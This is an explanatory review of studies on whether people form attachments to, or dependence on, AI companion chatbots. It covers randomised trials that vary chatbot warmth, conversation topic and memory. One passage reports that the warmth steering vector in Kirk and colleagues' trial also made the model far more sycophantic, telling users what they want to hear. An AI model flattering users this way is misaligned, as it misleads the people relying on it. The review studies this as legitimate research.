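The strictest recent assessment is a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Its team, led by Onour Impram, a clinical psychologist at Marmara University in Istanbul, and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University, compared what earlier studies of robots and chatbots had measured with strict definitions of attachment and addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the team found 12 original studies, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints. The studies described bonds that mattered to people, but did not establish full attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Impram and his colleagues concluded that involvement with social AI varies widely and does not follow a single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

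In one of the 12, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Support comes close to the safe-haven function, but this result falls short of the definition. It does not show whether Replika made the students more confident in the rest of their lives, or whether another chatbot would have done just as well.

The review has serious limits. The records of the original database search did not survive, so other researchers cannot check which studies the team found and rejected. Impram and his colleagues tried to compensate by checking every included source against published records. They removed a dissertation and a healthcare survey, and added a study they had overlooked, which combined app reviews with a survey of 66 users. They do not claim that the resulting set is exhaustive. It stops at 2025, and its dozen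 studies are spread over physical robots, scripted chatbots and language models, so there is little evidence on any one of them. The review was also narrative, meaning the team interpreted the studies without pooling their results.

A review can cover only what the original researchers looked for. If their questionnaires did not ask about a secure base, the lack of evidence for one does not show that users don't find one in a chatbot. The review gives good reason to stop calling every warm feeling toward a chatbot an attachment, but much less reason to believe that attachments to chatbots do not occur.

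D3, a research institute at Harvard, takes almost the opposite view, drawing on work by Julian De Freitas. It describes companions as "hyper attachment objects" because they combine instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection, and suggests that they exceed human partners in some respects. It cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Because these are ratings of closeness, they have the same weakness as the student survey, but they are hard to dismiss as casual liking.

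The two positions use "attachment" differently, so they disagree less than they appear to. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* uses it for closeness, disclosure and perceived support, which Ainsworth would not have accepted as sufficient. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a new term for an emotionally invested bond with a digital entity that responds or seems to respond. Many users are attached by these looser standards, but no study in the review established that any user met Ainsworth's stricter one.

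There is still a good case for caring about relationships that serve only some attachment functions. Aviles and Zeifman accept that many friendships and some romances are not full attachments, and those relationships can still matter a great deal. Fraley and Davis found that the more functions people had transferred to a friend or partner, the more caring, trust and intimacy they reported, which suggests that attachment is a matter of degree. A person whose companion serves only as a safe haven still turns to it at her worst moments. How it responds, and whether it is there at all, can affect her wellbeing even if it never becomes a secure base.

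The argument about addiction is similar but separate. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts that suggests instant, effortless wish-fulfilment encourages addictive use. Posts by people who say they can't stop are good evidence of what the experience is like, but they cannot show how common it is or that it is a distinct disorder. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a review of people whose companions changed or disappeared, also finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on a companion as a clinical disorder. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some scales for "AI dependence" measure strong emotional attachment but no signs of dependence, so a contented user could score as dependent.

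### Anxious attachment and problematic use

Attachment style may be more useful for predicting who gets into difficulty. In Heng and Zhang's survey of 504 adults in China, people with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use of conversational AI. They also reported stronger emotional attachment to it, which statistically accounted for part of the link. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* reports that the scale for problematic use included failed attempts to cut back, which makes it a closer measure of loss of control than hours of use. The article also describes a questionnaire on the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things, with statements such as "I think AI is alive".

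The link between anxiety and problematic use was stronger in people who saw AI as humanlike. According to Dashnaw's blog post about the study, *Why the Anxiously Attached Fall for Chatbots*, anxiety did not predict problematic use at all among those who saw little humanity in AI. If this holds up, companions that display feelings may be riskier for anxious users than for others.

The link has plausible explanations. Anxious people worry that others will reject or leave them, and a companion that always answers removes the most obvious cause for worry. *Making of romantic attachment bonds* also found that anxious people came to prefer their partner for closeness earlier in a relationship than less anxious people did. Fraley and Shaver suggested that insecure people might be drawn to a new partner who seems to solve the problems of the current one, but would still have the same doubts in the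 new relationship. Similarly, an anxious user might find a companion soothing at first and later start to worry about what the next update could change.

The survey cannot establish any of this, because the researchers did not vary participants' use of AI. Anxious people may also be quicker to describe their behaviour as a problem. In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active companion users and treated both age and attachment style as influences on intimacy, so anxiety is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

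Avoidant people may respond differently. Fraley and Davis found that people who dismiss the need for closeness were less likely to have formed an attachment to their partner, even after accounting for relationship length. After months of daily conversation, an avoidant user might therefore have formed only a habit, while an anxious user might have come to depend on the replies. An average across both would hide this difference, so trials of repeated conversation are more informative when they measure attachment style before the first session.

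## Trials of repeated conversation with AI

Several research groups have recruited people to talk to a chatbot repeatedly over several weeks and recorded how their feelings changed. These trials avoid much of the selection that distorts surveys of existing users, because participants have a reason to continue even if they find the chatbot dull. But most of the trials put everyone on the same schedule and randomised something else, such as how warm the chatbot was or what people talked about. Random assignment only supports conclusions about what researchers randomise, so the results are better evidence about the effects of a chatbot's behaviour than about the effects of using it often.

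Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They recruited 2,028 adults, a sample representative of the UK census, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily. The trial is therefore mostly evidence about people who are starting to talk to a chatbot often, and weaker evidence about people who have had an AI companion for years.

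### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues designed their trial around a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure something gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. People usually want what they like, but the two can separate, as when a gambler keeps betting long after it has stopped being fun. A milder, more common example is checking social media out of habit when one would rather be asleep. Kirk and colleagues cite Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who used this separation to explain addiction.

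The distinction matters for AI companions because liking and wanting can produce the same pattern of use. The woman with the jasmine might open the app every night because she enjoys the conversation, or because she feels uneasy when she doesn't. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly with a weekly question about how sad people felt when the conversations ended, which was also their measure of separation distress. This is an imperfect measure of wanting, because someone can be sad that a conversation has ended without feeling an urge to start another.

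### How the researchers varied warmth

The researchers wanted chatbots that differed mainly in relationship-seeking behaviour, which included jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. Users can talk a chatbot out of following written instructions, which are the obvious way to control this behaviour. When simulated users asked for less warmth, for instance by telling the chatbot to "act more like a tool", chatbots with written instructions dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

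They used a *steering vector* instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations while the model is running. If *h* stands for the activations at one layer, *v* for the steering vector and λ for its strength, the next layer receives

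*h* + λ*v*

To find *v*, Kirk and colleagues collected pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one impersonal. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the impersonal one more likely. They did not change the model's own parameters. They used Llama-3.1-70B, which is much smaller than the leading commercial models, because steering requires access to a model's internal workings.

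Each participant got a chatbot with its strength setting, λ, randomly set to one of five values from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), where 0 was the model's normal behavior. In a separate check with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, while the replies remained almost as coherent as before. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and gave some of the chatbots access to earlier conversations.

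The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. The warmer chatbots therefore probably agreed with people more, and the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

### Appeal over twenty sessions

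In the first session, people rated the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold versions (λ below 0) on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so the gap shrank by 0.36 points each time. There are 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth:

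11 − (19 × 0.36) = 11 − 6.8 = 4.2

The gap between the warm and cold versions shrank by 62%. Slightly more than half of that change came from people growing to like the cold versions more. The warm versions lost only about 3 points out of 100, so people liked them a little less but did not come to dislike them. If both trends continued in a straight line, the gap would close in the seventh week, but a four-week trial cannot show whether they would.

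People in both groups had the same number of sessions, but their ratings moved in opposite directions. The number of sessions alone cannot explain this, which counts against the simplest application of the mere-exposure effect to chatbots. The results fit better with the idea that people grow comfortable with something plain and a little bored with something entertaining.

Boredom did not extend to the chatbot's practical value. People found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this comparison stayed stable over the month. The other differences between warm and cold versions were larger:

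| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
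| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

The largest difference was in whether people saw the chatbot as a friend, although on average they still considered it more of a tool. Their view of it seems to have formed within the first week and then held steady. Earlier work cited in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) suggests that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form. This is much faster than the two years that Fraley and Davis found for romantic attachments, but calling a chatbot a friend is a much lower standard.

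### What happened to attachment

While liking for the warm versions declined, separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, including the coldest, and slightly faster with the warm ones. The fitted difference between warm and cold versions grew from just under 5 points in the first week to just over 7 in the fourth. Most of the effect of warmth was therefore present after a week, and the evidence that it grew later is fairly weak (p = 0.045).

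The general rise came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. They may have been sadder because the end was near, without being any more attached than a week earlier. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to stop after either two or four weeks, then comparing how much each group missed the chatbot.

Perceived understanding, by contrast, fell by 1.7 points a week, and a little faster with the warm versions. This measure combined how connected people felt to the chatbot, how well they felt it understood them and how aware they believed it was of their thoughts and feelings. Kirk and colleagues contrast this fall with healthy human relationships, in which the early excitement fades but attachment deepens and brings benefits. The contrast is real but small, since the advantage of the warm versions shrank by only two or three points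 over the month, and people still felt considerably better understood by them than by the cold ones.

In Ainsworth's terms, these questions cover separation distress and part of the safe-haven function, because reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions. They do not cover the secure base. The trial therefore shows only that a warmer chatbot can produce some features of attachment within a month.

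The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This fits the idea that confiding in someone and being comforted builds a bond. But the gap may partly reflect the questions asked, because someone who has debated policy for a week has less reason to want to take a personal problem back to the same chatbot.

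### Why the warmest chatbot was not the most attractive

Kirk and colleagues borrow the dose-response curve from pharmacology, where it shows how an effect changes as the dose increases. In their trial, the dose is the strength of relationship-seeking behaviour, λ, not the number of conversations.

Engagement, attachment, the desire for future companionship and the tendency to see the chatbot as a friend all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it than at 0.5. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. People may not accept software that displays a great deal of emotion or claims to have had experiences. The trial tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

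To compare these settings with real products, the researchers had another AI model score 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, below the peak of the curve. If the curve holds for larger models, a company that made such a model somewhat warmer could expect users to like it more and become more attached to it.

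### People who wanted the chatbot more as they liked it less

Average liking could fall and average wanting could rise without any participant experiencing both, if half enjoyed the chatbot less and the other half felt sadder without it. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each person, one for liking and one for separation distress, and sorted people by whether each trend was rising or falling.

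By the end, 45.2% of participants both liked and wanted the chatbot more, and 18.1% liked and wanted it less. Another 13.8% liked it more but wanted it less, which Kirk and colleagues call healthy satiation. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency formation.

The pattern was more common with the warm versions, with an odds ratio of 1.28. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The published figures imply that about 21% of people with a cold version showed the pattern, so the effect of warmth works out as follows:

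- The odds with a cold version are 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266.
- Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 with a warm version.
- Converting back to a rate gives 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 0.254, or about 25.4%.
- The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

For every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show the pattern. The odds ratio of 1.28 therefore corresponds to an increase of about 4 percentage points, not 28. Emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, the combination closest to a real companion, had a stronger effect. Compared with political conversations with a cold chatbot, they produced one extra case for every 11 people, a rise from roughly 18% to 27%.

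The label "dependency" needs some caution. The main classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it groups people whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly with people whose feelings changed greatly. The trend in sadness also rests on four weekly answers, the last given when the conversations were about to end. The classification does not require that people lost control of their use or neglected anything else in their lives. The comparison between warm and cold versions is more informative than the 23% figure, because the approaching end affected users of both.

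### One conversation compared with a month

Kirk and colleagues ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had a single conversation with one of the chatbots and completed a final survey a month later. Comparing this trial with the main one, in which people had conversations over a month, comes closest to testing the effect of how often people talk to a chatbot.

At the end of each trial, people learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, which implies a rate of about 28% in the shorter trial. People who said goodbye reported an average of 65.6 points of separation distress, compared with 35.9 among those who left at once.

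Some of these goodbyes were probably just polite. More than a quarter of people said goodbye to a chatbot they had met only once, and goodbyes were also fairly common among people with the coldest version. Averaged across strengths, warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version. Warmth had a clearer effect on farewells in Bickmore and Picard's trial of Laura, where a fond goodbye took hardly any extra time.

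Both trials drew from the same pool of participants, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one or the other. People who joined the month-long trial may have been more patient, or more interested in AI, from the start. They also had to keep attending, and the 11% who dropped out may have included those who disliked the chatbot most.

The two trials also measured people's intention to seek AI companionship at different times. A month of conversations with a warm chatbot increased that intention, while the trial of a single conversation found no increase. But people in the month-long trial answered soon after their most recent conversation, and people in the single-conversation trial answered a month after theirs. The single conversation may have had no effect, or its effect may have worn off by then.

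*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* gives some reason to think that talking to an AI can make people want to do it again. In two of its experiments, people said whether they would prefer to share a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. The experiments measured this willingness immediately afterwards, so the effect of one conversation may be brief, but daily conversations would renew it before it faded.

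### Effects on mood and health

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact before and after the month, and combined them into two scores for emotional and social health. Warmth had no detectable effect on either. For emotional health, the estimated difference between warm and cold versions was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. An interval that narrow rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm, but warmth could still have seriously harmed a few people, because that would barely change an average across two thousand.

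People who talked about their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This does not necessarily mean that confiding in a chatbot is harmful, because people who had emotional conversations for a month ended up about the same as those who had one conversation, while those who discussed policy for a month ended up slightly better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed a benefit they could have got from something else. This interpretation depends on comparing the two trials, so it is open to the same objections as the one about goodbyes.

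The warm versions did make people feel better immediately after a conversation, by 2.5 points more than the cold versions, but this benefit also shrank over the month. Short studies may therefore measure the benefit when it is largest. Kirk and colleagues cite *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and others, which includes a week-long study, among the evidence of benefits. If the good effects come early, a benefit over one week is consistent with no lasting change after four.

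### A companion compared with word games

These results don't show how people would have fared without a chatbot, because that requires giving some participants another activity. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. They chose word games because these also involve typing alone on a device, but without a social partner. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done the task and earned bonuses for doing it on more days. The 155 who finished the study did their task on about 6.6 days a week in both groups.

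The trial therefore randomised whether people had daily contact with a companion, but not how much contact they had. It found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or how people thought the task affected their relationships. But with about 78 people in each group, it would miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time. A difference that small could still matter, so the result is much less conclusive than Kirk and colleagues' null finding, although it addresses a more basic question.

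The groups differed in one way. After one week and again after two, people using Replika reported more desire for company, support and someone to talk to than people playing word games. After the first week, they averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 for the other group. Daily conversation with a companion may have made people want more conversation, with it or with anyone else. But both averages are near the bottom of the scale and the difference was gone by day 21, so it could also be a chance finding among the many comparisons the researchers made.

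Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on *anthropomorphism*, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. People who wanted more social connection at the start saw Replika as more humanlike (correlation 0.40), and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships with friends and family (0.52), which they mostly said was good. Loneliness at the start did not predict how humanlike Replika seemed, which suggests that wanting social connection and being lonely are different enough to measure separately.

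The researchers propose that a desire for connection leads people to anthropomorphise a chatbot, and that this makes the chatbot affect their social lives. But they did not randomly vary how humanlike Replika seemed, so this part of the study has the same weaknesses as a survey. In the control group, people who attributed more human qualities to the word games also reported that the games had more effect on their relationships (a correlation of 0.33). A game like Wordle seems unlikely to affect family relationships much, so part of the correlation may come from some people giving higher answers to every question. Scores on the broader social health scale, which asked about people's lives without mentioning the chatbot, showed no link with anthropomorphism.

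### When people decide how much to talk

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial with 981 people, run in collaboration with OpenAI. They randomly varied whether the chatbot communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and whether participants discussed personal subjects, non-personal subjects or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. Participants had to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and could continue for as long as they wanted. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, about 11 per person per day.

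The paper's revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever condition they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to report more emotional dependence and problematic use.

Although the trial was large and randomised, participants decided after it began how much extra time to spend talking. Whatever made heavy users talk for longer could also have made their outcomes worse, so the finding about them does not show that the extra time was the cause.

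Heavy users of a chatbot can be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 100 of 200 participants are lonely and score 3 on a loneliness scale, while the other 100 score 2. If 70 of the lonely participants and 30 of the others become heavy users, the heavy users will average 2.7 and the light users 2.3.

Researchers can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by accounting for how lonely people were on the first day. A breakup in the second week, for example, could still increase both loneliness and use. The finding is a reason to worry about heavy users, but it does not establish that they would have done better with less use.

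The lack of effects from the assigned conditions supports only limited conclusions, too. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), another paper on the trial, notes that 28 days may be too short for changes in wellbeing to appear, and that assigning people a voice and a subject may have made their conversations less natural and less emotional than voluntary ones. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so comparing the versions would not have revealed whether all of them made people slightly lonelier.

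This result can be reconciled with Kirk and colleagues' finding that emotional conversations increased reliance, because the two trials measured different things. Wanting to talk a problem over with a chatbot, or using its advice, is much milder than feeling unable to cope without it. Four weeks of personal conversation could easily increase the first without affecting the second.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a later analysis of the same 981 people, did find that daily conversations shifted people's preferences toward discussing personal matters with an AI instead of with other people, but only when the conversations turned personal. So people who show no measurable increase in dependence may still become more inclined to take personal problems to a chatbot. If they act on that preference, they will use it more, and the earlier conversations will account for part of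 the link between heavy use and attachment.

### Randomising frequency itself

A direct test would randomly assign people to different numbers of conversations with the same chatbot over the same period. Reis and colleagues ran a similar test with human strangers, who chatted online between one and eight times and liked each other more the more they chatted. None of the trials described here did this with a chatbot.

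Comparing separate trials with different schedules is a poor way to learn how the schedule affects users. Guingrich and Graziano describe earlier studies in which people chatted for five or ten minutes, either daily or once every three days. One of them, by Croes and Antheunis, had no control group and dates from 2021, before chatbots built on large language models became widely available. Any difference between its results and those of a daily trial in 2025 could come from the schedule or from the chatbot.

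A five-week Microsoft study by Chandra and colleagues addressed the question more directly. It compared people who were encouraged to use AI with people who used AI and the internet as they normally would. Guingrich and Graziano count this study as evidence against the view that people become unusually attached or addicted to companion chatbots. But the comparison group was free to use AI and may have used it often, which would make any effect of the additional use harder to detect.

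Researchers testing the effect of frequency would also have to decide what to hold constant. They could hold total time constant by assigning one group seven ten-minute conversations a week and another group two 35-minute conversations. If the first group became more attached, the cause would be the repeated contact, not the total time. The researchers would also have to keep the chatbot's memory from growing faster in that group.

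Some participants won't follow their schedules. Someone limited to two conversations a week may open ChatGPT for a third after a bad night. Researchers can still compare the groups as assigned, including everyone who broke the rules. If many people break them, this comparison will understate the effect of frequency, but it keeps the benefit of randomisation, which researchers lose if they group people by how much they actually talked.

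Researchers could also recruit existing users and ask a random half of them to cut their sessions by half for a month, then measure how much they missed the companion, whether they saw friends more often and whether they returned to their old habits afterwards. This would test a daily limit on the people it would affect most, whereas a trial with newcomers can only test whether a limit prevents attachment.

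## Trials of memory and personalisation

Two large trials in which people talked to a chatbot repeatedly randomised whether it remembered them. Most people would expect memory to deepen a bond, because a friend who remembers to ask how an interview went seems to care.

Companion users describe something similar. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, one woman says her companion would suddenly mention a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel that it cared about her. People interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of privacy, gradually told their companions more, partly because the companions remembered past conversations. One described ChatGPT, by contrast, as a "very intelligent box that I put information into".

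Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, offers one explanation. It holds that a relationship deepens as two people tell each other more about themselves. Disclosure grows in breadth (the range of topics, and the time and detail people give to each) and in depth (how intimate it is), and people continue as long as the rewards seem to outweigh the costs. A chatbot without memory raises the costs, because the woman with the jasmine would have to explain who her manager is every night before she could say anything new about him.

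Memory might also make a chatbot seem more responsive. In online chats that Reis and colleagues arranged, the better-liked strangers seemed more responsive. When software recalls a detail, this is weaker evidence of understanding and care than it seems, because people tend to remember what matters to them, whereas a program can store everything a user types at almost no cost.

Earlier chatbot studies gave these ideas mixed support. Guingrich and Graziano report that in a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people got to know the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks, and both their attraction to it and their self-disclosure fell. A twelve-week study cited in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* found that people came to discuss a narrower range of subjects with a chatbot, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The same paper cites work on CareCall, a system for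 public health check-ins, whose long-term memory encouraged familiarity and more disclosure about health. In *From speaking like a person to being personal*, Araujo and Bol (2023) followed 179 people through repeated conversations with an agent that could personalise the conversations. They concluded that personalisation and repeated exposure interact, so a single conversation is a poor test of either.

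### Five days of relationship advice

The most direct test is the five-day Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues. They analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The trial compared a memory group, a control group whose chatbot kept nothing, and a survey group whose chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and values. Everyone filled in the questionnaire, so answering it could not have caused any difference between the groups.

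After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures, showing two circles with more or less overlap, to indicate how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness rose by 0.15 points a session in the control group. There are four steps from the first session to the fifth, so the total rise was 4 × 0.15 = 0.60 points. The estimates for the other groups were much the same:

| What the chatbot received | Rise per session | Rise from first to fifth session |
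|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Summary of earlier conversations | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Profile from the questionnaire | 0.13 | 0.52 |

Memory therefore added about 0.12 points over the five days, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.12 to 0.36. Even the top of that range is small compared with the standard deviation between participants' ratings, which was about 2.2 points. Participants rated the chatbot with memory 0.8 points more personalised than the control version on a seven-point scale, so the result is not due to their overlooking the memory.

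Akbulut and colleagues attribute the general rise in closeness to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone had five sessions, so there was no group with fewer. The topics, in the order the paper lists them, also became more personal, starting with what people value in a relationship and ending with an old hurt and a difficult conversation the person needed to have. People may have felt closer to the chatbot because of what they were discussing.

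### More disclosure without more closeness

People in all three groups said their conversations became more intimate over the five days, and memory made no difference to that either. In their messages, however, disclosures rose slightly more with memory. The researchers had a language model count each time a participant revealed a feeling, an opinion, a personal experience or a fact about themselves. The count rose by 0.156 per session in the control group and by 0.252 in the memory group. From the first session to the last, that is a rise of 0.62 against 1.01, so memory added about 0.4 disclosures to a conversation that typically contained three.

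People may reveal more to a chatbot with memory without noticing. Opinions and personal experiences accounted for most of the difference. But the count of disclosures is weak evidence of intimacy, since the model's instructions gave a preference for red wine over white as an example of an opinion to include.

In another test, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant. Half of the 20 suggestions were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. On average, the memory group accepted about 0.5 more workable suggestions than the control group, but no more of the impossible ones. This looks more like sensible use of help than overreliance. The differences in workable suggestions and disclosure counts both came from exploratory analyses that did not correct for multiple comparisons, so either could be due to chance.

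Other results pointed the opposite way. After the first session, people in the memory group were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points out of 7. Memory cannot have caused this, because there were no earlier sessions to remember. A more likely cause is the instructions on tailoring replies, which both personalised chatbots had and the control lacked. Comparing the memory and control groups therefore tests the combined effect of memory and those instructions. Although approval of seeking advice or care from a chatbot rose overall, people in the memory group were less likely than the control group to find it acceptable by the end, which is surprising if memory leads people to rely on AI.

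### Comfort with human advisers

Akbulut and colleagues also asked people how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert such as a therapist. They report that comfort with the human advisers fell in the control and memory groups. After the study, adjusting for their earlier answers, people were less comfortable asking each type of human adviser than asking the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.62 points for a friend, 0.66 for an expert and 1.26 for an acquaintance. In the survey group, the gap between chatbot and expert was 0.30 points smaller.

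The researchers suggest that a chatbot given a user's survey answers comes across as a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation is easier to use as a substitute for a person. But comfort with people also fell in the control group, whose chatbot recalled nothing, so memory was evidently not necessary for the fall.

It is also unclear whether AI was responsible, because every group used it. Spending five days on old hurts and strained relationships could by itself make people more hesitant to confide in a friend. The wording of one question also changed, from AI chatbots such as ChatGPT before the study to the chatbot the person had just used for five days. Some of the gap may reflect familiarity with that chatbot. A group that worked through the same topics in a private journal would help separate these explanations.

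### Memory over four weeks

Five days may be too short for memory to matter, but the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues also randomised memory. A separate language model summarised each day's conversation, and then each week's, for the chatbot to use later. The summaries covered facts about the user, preferences, emotions and previous advice. They also recorded anything the chatbot had said about itself, such as a name, so that the chatbot could keep a consistent identity.

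This memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It shifted people about 3 points out of 100 towards seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool, and about 4.5 points towards saying that AI assistants seem conscious. Warmth had larger effects on both, at 14.5 and 11 points.

People could feel remembered even when the chatbot had no memory of them. Kirk and colleagues report that 83.6% of people with the memory version detected personalisation, but so did 33.0% of people without it. Warm versions also seemed about 9 points more personalised than cold ones, even without memory. Friendly, attentive replies can apparently give users the impression that the chatbot knows them.

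If what matters is feeling remembered, this illusion would hide part of memory's effect, because the share of people who felt remembered differed by only about 51 percentage points between the two groups, not 100. If memory worked only through people noticing it, the effect of feeling remembered on seeing the chatbot as a friend would be about 3 ÷ 0.51, or 6 points. That is twice the measured difference but less than half the effect of warmth, so the illusion cannot explain most of the gap between the effects of memory and warmth.

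### Being remembered and feeling remembered

Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) examined this feeling more closely in a smaller study, *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*. They had 24 university students talk to a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. The agent searched past conversations for relevant material at every turn and opened each session after the first by mentioning something the student had said before.

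When students felt more remembered in one session, they were more comfortable disclosing things in the next, and greater comfort went with greater enjoyment. On a seven-point scale, one extra point of feeling remembered predicted 0.165 points more comfort, and each point of comfort went with 0.497 points more enjoyment. The indirect effect was therefore 0.082 points (0.165 × 0.497). Feeling remembered had almost no other link with later enjoyment. This roughly fits social penetration theory, with memory helping because it leads people to say more.

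But the reverse relationship was stronger. Each extra point of enjoyment predicted a score 0.343 points higher for feeling remembered in the next session. Students who were enjoying themselves may have noticed the agent's memory more, or given it more credit. The measure also combined "remembers past conversations" with "understands me", and a chatbot can seem understanding without remembering anything. Since every student had the version with memory, the study cannot show what memory caused.

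### When memory goes wrong

Trials compare companions with and without memory, but in practice memory can be incomplete, out of date or badly timed. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* describes these problems in detail, based on a 14-day test in which 19 people completed 1,093 sessions with PAIR, a companion that helps people manage their emotions. Each evening, a language model summarised the day in a note of up to 150 words, covering recurring concerns, the user's corrections and how earlier suggestions had turned out.

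Users liked some of what PAIR remembered. One had told PAIR that they always went straight home after work and felt inactive. After they began visiting a café instead, PAIR brought up the change and praised it. Another user was surprised when PAIR recalled a small detail they had mentioned only once, a week or two earlier.

Twelve of the 19 users said the companion had forgotten things, and nine said their corrections did not last or that they had given up making them. One found that a later check-in had lost the details of a presentation discussed earlier the same day. This may be because PAIR wrote its summary only after the evening session. One user also complained that the companion held on to some information too firmly, treating occasional activities from the introductory interview as regular habits.

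Users' ratings of how well PAIR understood them were high from the start, averaging 5.45 out of 7. They rose by only about 0.16 points over the two weeks, which could be due to chance. PAIR had no comparison group, so its ratings might have fallen without memory. Still, the ratings gave little sign that two weeks of notes made people feel much better understood.

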